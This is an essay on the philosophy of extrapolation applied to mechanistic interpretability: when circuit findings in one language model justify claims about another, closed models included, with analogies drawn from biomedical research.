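The philosopher Daniel Steel named the problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, had already used it to criticise animal experiments. For any source and target, the argument is:

1. A finding about the source is good evidence about the target only if the two don't differ in any way that matters to the finding.
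2. To know that they don't, a researcher must know how the mechanism works in the target.
3. A researcher who knows how the mechanism works in the target can work out the effect there without the source.
4. So the source study is either poor evidence about the target or unnecessary.

One of LaFollette and Shanks's examples is phenol, which mammals make easier to excrete by attaching sulphate or glucuronic acid to it. Pigs use glucuronic acid for 95% of it. Rats use sulphate for 45% and glucuronic acid for 40%, and humans use sulphate for 80% and glucuronic acid for 12%. A researcher who had studied only pigs would have been wrong about the main human pathway. Rats would have been a closer match, but the researcher couldn't have known this until someone measured the human pathway, and that measurement would have answered the question without the rat data.

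LaFollette and Shanks still think that animal studies are a good source of hypotheses, which researchers must then test in humans. Circuits found in one language model can likewise suggest hypotheses about another. Tigges and colleagues knew what to look for in Pythia because Wang and colleagues had already described S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. A source study can therefore save researchers a lot of searching in an open target model, even if it is poor evidence about that model. In a closed model, outsiders have no way to test a hypothesis about attention heads.

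One way out of the circle is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out the odd consequence that extrapolation would be easiest to justify when people know least about the two systems, because they would then know of the fewest differences between them. For example, a company could strengthen the case for applying GPT-2 findings to its own model by publishing less about that model.

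Measuring the target's circumstances doesn't solve the problem either, as Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues. Suppose smaller classes help students more when their teachers are better, so that

effect of smaller classes = b + gW

where W is teacher quality. A researcher can measure W in a new school district, but the formula gives the right answer only if b and g are the same there. Finding g in the new district generally means changing class sizes there, which would reveal the effect directly.

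The prompt-mix formula for language models has the same weakness. Counting the target's prompts gives the share of each type, but not how much the ablation lowers accuracy on each type.

### Comparing only some of the stages

Steel argues that a researcher needs to know only part of the mechanism in the target. In his method, comparative process tracing, the researcher first works out the mechanism in the source, stage by stage, then compares source and target only at the stages where a difference is likely and would change the conclusion. The most useful stage to compare is a bottleneck, a late stage through which every effect must pass, because an earlier difference matters only if it produces a difference there.

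Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from mould on spoiled food. It causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. As Trott recounts, researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first stage was similar in all three. In the second, mice neutralised the product of the first stage very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rat liver cells, that product bound to DNA and caused a characteristic mutation, which also appeared in human cells in the laboratory. Steel concludes that rats are a better guide to humans than mice are.

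Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, reply that this is still circular because the comparisons used human material, and once a human study is available, the rat study is redundant. But the rat study adds evidence that the human study lacks. The human cells showed the DNA damage but could not show that a person would develop cancer, while the rats showed that the same damage goes with cancer in a living animal. Neither study covers the whole chain, and together they make a better case than either alone.

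Howick and colleagues also ask how anyone can know that every effect passes through the supposed bottleneck. Doctors once gave heart patients drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, expecting to prevent sudden deaths. In a trial with 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those who took either of two such drugs had died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest after ten months, compared with 1.2% of those on placebo. The drugs had triggered another mechanism that nobody had suspected.

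This objection is especially serious for transformers. An effect can usually bypass any particular head through the residual stream, and backup heads can take over from ablated ones. The final residual stream is a bottleneck, but comparing two models there is little different from comparing their answers.

In an open model, comparative process tracing also saves little work, because a researcher who patches an early layer to see whether a late signal changes gets the model's answer from the same run. The method could help where the outcome takes a lot of time or work to measure, for example when the model must finish a week-long project before anyone can score it.

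In a closed model, outsiders can't observe any of the stages. Khosrowi adds that the method is less suited to predicting the effect of something that has never happened in the target. In the aflatoxin case, both the poison and the cancer had already occurred in humans, and the question was whether one caused the other. By contrast, bed nets prevent malaria only if people hang them up, and some people use them for fishing instead. Where nobody has handed out nets, there are no data on what people do with them. Similarly, a closed model's ordinary answers don't show what happens when someone ablates its heads.

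Khosrowi suggests asking the people concerned what they would do with a net. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to ask it how it works, but Barez and colleagues consider such self-reports weak evidence and recommend checking them with interventions on the model's internals. Researchers who lack access to a closed model's internals cannot run that check.

### What else the mechanism needs

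Even a shared mechanism may need conditions that only the source provides. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright calls these support factors. One of her examples, which Howick and colleagues retell, is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that provided food and health education for mothers and young children. Severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months. A similar programme in Bangladesh had little effect, although the children's biology was presumably much the same. Families there often used the food to replace other members' meals. Men did the shopping, and in some households the mother-in-law rather than the mother made decisions about food.

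The effects of attention heads also depend on support factors. S-inhibition heads can change the answer only if later heads respond to their signal. Whether copy-suppression heads help or hurt depends on how likely each name already is when they act.

LaFollette and Shanks give a general condition for partial similarity to be enough. Suppose the source has parts a, b, c, d and e, and the target has a, b, c, x and y. A finding that depends only on a, b and c should carry over, but only if those three don't interact with the parts that differ. In a transformer, they usually do interact, through the residual stream. *Causal Disanalogy I* (LaFollette and Shanks, 1996) adds that the intervention itself may differ, as when laboratory rats receive a poison by a different route from people. Syed's steering vectors had this problem, since some of them grew longer when translated.

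Howick and colleagues raise two further objections to relying on mechanisms, one of which applies more strongly to language models than the other. The first is that researchers discover mechanisms under artificial conditions. In the laboratory, St John's wort activates enzymes that break down many drugs, including steroids, but a clinical study found no drop in patients' steroid levels. The same doubt applies to the IOI circuit, because the evidence for it comes from 15 sentence templates.

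Howick and colleagues' other objection is that mechanisms can behave paradoxically. Some epilepsy drugs occasionally cause seizures. They say that insisting an unknown part of the mechanism must explain the reversal assumes determinism. That assumption is reasonable for neural networks, because the same weights and input give the same logits, apart from small rounding differences. If an intervention has opposite effects in two models, something in their weights or inputs explains it, and researchers with access to both models can look for it.

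Howick and colleagues accept that knowing a mechanism sometimes helps, often as a warning. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks down the drug, and liver function declines with age, so doctors should have suspected the danger. Knowing how a circuit works can provide similar warnings, such as that a patch on a stored pair of tokens has to come one token later in Mamba than in a transformer.

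### Arguing from a reference class

A track record can also justify a prediction, even if the mechanism is unknown. The record comes from a reference class, which is a group of cases similar to the new one. *Extrapolation of Carcinogenicity Between Species* (Gold, Manley and Ames, 1992) reports that about 75% of the chemicals that cause cancer in one rodent species also cause it in a second. So if a new chemical causes cancer in one rodent species, there is some reason to expect it to do so in another, even if nobody knows how.

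The record has to include failures as well as successes. LaFollette and Shanks discuss the claim that about thirty chemicals known to cause cancer in humans all cause it in rats at high doses. But in one set of tests, rats also developed cancer from 19 of 20 chemicals that probably do not cause it in humans. If rats react to all of the dangerous chemicals and 95% of the others, a positive test multiplies the odds that a chemical is dangerous by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Similarly, all 12 models that Yin and Steinhardt studied had induction heads, so finding them in another model would tell us very little about how well it learns from examples.

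The strength of the argument depends on what the members of the class share:

- The same recipe with different seeds. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), different seeds of Pythia 14M learned to interpret ambiguous words along very similar trajectories, but the important attention heads were in different layers. This class supports a prediction about when an ability appears, but not about where its heads are. Rodents show a similar pattern. Rats and mice gave the same result for 70% of chemicals, but for only 51% when the cancer had to be in the same organ.
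- Shared ancestry. Species that are closely related can still differ in the mechanism that matters, as rats and mice do with aflatoxin. Ancestry is better evidence for language models, because fine-tuning tends to preserve circuits that already work. If a company builds a closed product on an open model, findings about the open model may therefore apply to the product.
- The same general design. Most language models are transformers trained to predict text, but this class is so broad that it includes models in which the same heads have opposite effects.

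A small sample of models is also weak evidence about the rest of their class. Suppose researchers find a mechanism in all five models they examine. If the models are independent draws from the class, the share of models with the mechanism could be as low as 55% at the 95% confidence level, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. To support a share of at least 90% at that level, they would need to find the mechanism in 29 models out of 29. Five sizes of Pythia don't count as five independent draws. And developers of closed models often disclose too little for outsiders to tell which class a model belongs to.

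### Behavioural signatures

Another approach is to look for behaviour that only one mechanism would produce. Khosrowi describes process tracing as a search for distinctive marks that should be present if, and preferably only if, a mechanism is operating. If the language model is closed, those marks have to appear in its answers.

Right answers seldom show which algorithm a model uses, because many algorithms give them. LaFollette and Shanks warn against inferring the same mechanism from the same function. For example, birds and mammals both oxygenate their blood, but air flows one way through a bird's lungs and in and out of a mammal's. A model's errors are better evidence of which algorithm it uses.

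The two accounts of addition in language models imply different errors. If a model estimates the size of a sum and works out its last digit separately, a slightly wrong estimate should give an answer that has the right last digit but is off by about ten. If it computes each digit separately, it should sometimes get one digit badly wrong. For 402 + 201 = 603, the answer 593 would favour the first account, because it is close to the right total but has two wrong digits, and 653 would favour the second. If a model never gets such sums wrong, a researcher would need to test it on harder sums or examine the probabilities it gives to wrong answers.

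It is hard to show that only one mechanism would produce a given behavioral signature, such as a pattern of errors. Suppose a researcher gives mechanism A a 50% chance of being present, and expects the pattern with 90% probability if A is present and 10% if it isn't. Observing the pattern raises the probability of A to 90%. But if mechanisms nobody has thought of raise the chance of seeing the pattern without A to 50%, the probability of A rises to only 64%. A signature can therefore rule out some rival mechanisms, but not all of them. It also can't show which components carry out the algorithm or what ablating them would do.

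### Automating the work, or studying each model directly

If computers could quickly find the mechanisms in any new model, researchers might not need to extrapolate. Barez and colleagues describe one common method, in which a sparse autoencoder extracts features and a language model writes a description of each feature after reading texts that strongly activate it. Another model then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on new text. Researchers score the description by the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. They have also automated the search for circuits.

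*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* gives two replies to this objection. The first is that a theory of when findings generalise explains what makes models alike or different, which is worth knowing for its own sake and is a sign of progress in the field. The second is that researchers with automated descriptions of many models would also need a vocabulary for comparing them. Both replies are reasonable, but they leave much of the practical objection unanswered. If researchers could analyse an open model easily and reliably, they would have little need for evidence from another model to learn about it.

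Automated interpretability isn't yet reliable enough to establish causal claims about each new target model. In their position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note that a good description predicts when a feature is active but doesn't establish what the feature causes. They cite work in which descriptions scored well even on random structure. Evidence that a tool works on small models also may not carry over to the target. Vitenko's tool for describing activations did much worse on larger Qwen models than on the one it was trained for. Automation also doesn't give outsiders access to a closed model or let anyone examine a model that doesn't exist yet.

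Some researchers may prefer to give up on generalising and study each important model directly. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that if universality were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on "a handful of models of particular societal importance" and hope that these stopped changing every year. The medical counterpart is the n-of-1 trial, in which one patient alternates at random between a treatment and a control. Howick and colleagues point out that such trials usually avoid the problem of extrapolation, because the patient studied is also the one to be treated, but that they suit only fairly stable, chronic conditions. A trained model is more stable than a patient because its weights don't change unless someone trains it further.

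Studying the model directly is clearly the best option for a developer deciding whether to rely on an intervention in its own model. But the study has to be repeated for each new version, and Barez and colleagues say that detailed analysis of the largest models is expensive and sometimes intractable. Using the previous version's results to decide what to recheck is still extrapolation, but it is fairly safe if the new version is a fine-tuned copy of the old one.

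### How much evidence each claim needs

How much a researcher must learn about the target model depends on the claim. The table is for researchers who have found a mechanism in a source model and want to make a claim about another model.

| Claim about the target | Least evidence needed in the target | A result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A similar component exists | Recorded activations in which a component passes the test used in the source, and none in an untrained copy does | A search of every component finds none, using a test that works on models known to have one |
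| The target uses the same algorithm | Swapping each intermediate value, with a translation fixed in advance, gives the answers that this algorithm predicts and its known rivals don't | On new prompts, the swaps reliably give answers that the algorithm rules out |
| The intervention has an effect of the same sign | The intervention itself on a sample of prompts, compared with a random one of equal size | A clear effect in the opposite direction |
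| The effect has a given size | The same experiment, with the strength fixed in advance and enough prompts for a precise estimate | A confidence interval that excludes the claimed size |
| The capability is present | Reliable success across the stated tasks and conditions, including questions on which known shortcuts fail | Repeated failure within the stated tasks and conditions |

The claims are ordered by how much one has to assume to infer them from the source mechanism, from least to most. They don't form a strict logical hierarchy. For example, an intervention can have the same sign in two models that use different algorithms, and a model can have a capability through a mechanism that nobody has found. As Joshi and colleagues stress, a result like the one in the third row doesn't show that the mechanism is necessary for the behaviour.

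### One claim about a closed model

Suppose a closed model nearly always completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Someone claims it does this the same way GPT-2 small does, by detecting the repeated name and turning attention away from it.

Outsiders can't record the target model's activations, so they have to infer whether it has a similar component from other models that have been studied. Researchers have found S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small and in several sizes of Pythia. If each model family counts as one independent draw, that is two successes out of two, which is compatible with as few as 22% of families having these heads. It is plausible that the target model has them too, but two families are too few to establish it.

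**The model uses the same algorithm.** This claim predicts behaviour that anyone can test. In "John and Mary went to the store. Mary was thirsty, so John gave a drink to", both names appear twice. A model that relies only on repetition to rule out a name should do worse here than on the original sentence, and so should one that picks the less frequent name. Adding a third "John" would distinguish the two, because picking the less frequent name would then favour "Mary", while ruling out every repeated name would still favour neither. A model that works out who is giving the drink should answer "Mary" every time. If the closed model does so, it probably doesn't rely on repetition alone, though it might still use heads that detect repetition alongside something else.

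**Blocking the signal has an effect of the same sign.** If the model has a signal to avoid John and uses it, blocking the signal should lower accuracy. But other components could compensate, and copy-suppression heads show that the sign can change between model families. Testing this requires access to the model's activations.

A claim about the size of an effect cannot be justified without examining the target model, because blocking the signal can reduce accuracy by very different amounts in two models that start with the same accuracy.

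Behavioral tests can justify a claim that a model has a capability. Suppose the claim is that the model can keep track of who gives what to whom in a short story. People without access to the model's internals can test this by writing hundreds of stories that vary the names, the order of events and how often each person appears, including many in which choosing the least-mentioned person gives the wrong answer. If the model reliably succeeds, it has the capability over that range of stories, whether or not it contains any S-inhibition heads.
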